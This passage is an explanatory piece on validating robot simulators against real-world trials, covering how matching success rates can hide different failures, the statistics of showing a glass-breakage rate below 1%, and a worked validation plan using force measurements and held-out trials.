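A single simulator setting can also determine whether simulated and real success rates agree, as the wall-sliding setting did in Habitat. A validation result therefore applies only to the settings the researchers tested.

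### The same score for different reasons

In one Genie Sim task, the G2 robot had to pick up a named object. It scored 0.83 in reality and 0.82 in simulation, but it seems to have failed for partly different reasons. The real robot followed the instruction in every attempt and grasped the object in 66%, while the simulated robot followed the instruction in 83% and grasped the object in 68%. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts or define the stages exactly.

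A simulator can match a real robot's success rate and still be misleading about safety, because some failures cause damage and others don't. For example, a robot might fail in 10% of attempts both in simulation and in reality. If it reaches for the wrong glass and stops in every simulated failure, but drops and breaks the right glass in every real one, the success rates are equal but the breakage rates differ by 10 percentage points.

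A small average difference between simulated and real results can still be too large when the event is rare. A difference of 4 percentage points is good agreement for a success rate of 80%. But if a developer wants to show that a robot breaks fewer than 1% of glasses, an error of that size is four times the limit.

### What real trials can show about rare damage

A robot that breaks 5% of the glasses it handles has a 36% chance of breaking none in 20 trials (0.95²⁰). If none break, the results of a simulator that wrongly predicts no breakage would match the real test perfectly.

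If none of n independent trials produces a break, the highest breakage rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Real trials without a break | Highest plausible breakage rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy breaks glasses in fewer than 1% of trials takes 299 trials with no broken glass, or 473 if the developer decides in advance to allow one. Adding trials only after a glass breaks would make a bad policy more likely to pass.

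A good policy can also fail this test. One that breaks 0.5% of glasses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without breaking one. At a breakage rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Running more simulated episodes reduces the number of real trials needed only if there is separate evidence that the simulator predicts breakage correctly. Measured forces can provide some of that evidence, because every trial produces a force reading even if nothing breaks.

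### A validation plan for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a policy breaks fewer than 1 in 100 glasses when it moves them from a table to a shelf. The developer first has to specify which glasses the claim covers, whether they are full or empty and wet or dry, which gripper and shelf the robot uses, and how the starting positions vary. The developer also has to decide what the simulation is for. In this example, it predicts forces and finds dangerous cases, while real trials establish the breakage rate.

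**Instrumented drops.** The developer puts a fast force sensor under a piece of the real shelf and drops glasses onto it from several heights, such as 1, 2 and 5 cm, and at different angles. The sensor should take at least 6,000 readings per second, and its mounting must not make the shelf noticeably softer. The developer then fits the simulator's contact stiffness to some of the drops and uses the others to check the predicted peak force and contact time.

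The developer also breaks a batch of glasses to find out how much their strength varies. The weakest of 30 glasses typically breaks at a load that would break about 3% of all such glasses, so the developer has to extrapolate to find the load that would break 1%. Under the Weibull distribution, that load is 63% of σ₀ if m = 10 but only 40% if m = 5. Glasses from other production batches may be weaker.

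To pass grip and slip tests, a simulation must reproduce how hard a robot's fingers squeeze a glass and how hard a pull makes the glass slip. A dummy glass with force sensors measures the squeeze during a real grasp. To measure slip, the robot grips a real glass at a known force while a device pulls on it with increasing force until it moves. Repeating this with dry, wet and greasy glasses gives a range of friction coefficients.

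These measurements leave a range of possible values for stiffness, friction and breaking strength. The developer runs the policy in simulation across these ranges, also varying the timestep and solver settings as described earlier. If the predicted breakage rate varies from 0.2% to 4%, the simulation can't show whether the claim is true, and the developer should more precisely measure the parameter that causes most of the variation.

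The simulation can also identify the worst cases for real tests, such as a heavy, wet glass near the edge of the shelf. The developer has to count these deliberately difficult trials separately, because including them would distort the estimated breakage rate. *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), a worked example for ASME's V&V 40, describes a similar search for the worst-case size of a knee implant part for fatigue testing.

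Before the held-out real trials, the developer fixes the policy, engine version and settings, and records the simulator's predictions. Each trial's prediction includes a range that should contain the measured peak force 95% of the time. The starting positions and glasses should be a random sample of the conditions the claim covers. Each trial needs a new glass, because earlier knocks may have weakened a used one.

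In 299 trials, about 15 peak forces should fall outside their predicted ranges. If 60 do, the simulator's force predictions have failed, even if no glass broke. If the forces match but two glasses break, the simulator may be right about the forces, but the claim about the policy remains unproven. The 299 trials would take about 30 hours at the pace of Kadian and colleagues' navigation tests, which took about six minutes per run.

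If the forces match and no glass breaks, the developer could report the result along with the conditions it covers: "For dry, empty tumblers weighing 200 to 300 grams, placed on this wooden shelf with these rubber fingers, the breakage rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The force predictions apply to landing speeds up to 0.5 metres per second with the listed engine version and settings." The developer should also test conditions in combination, because a simulator that is accurate for heavy glasses and for fast landings may still be wrong about a heavy glass that lands fast. Wet glasses, wineglasses or a retrained policy would need new evidence.
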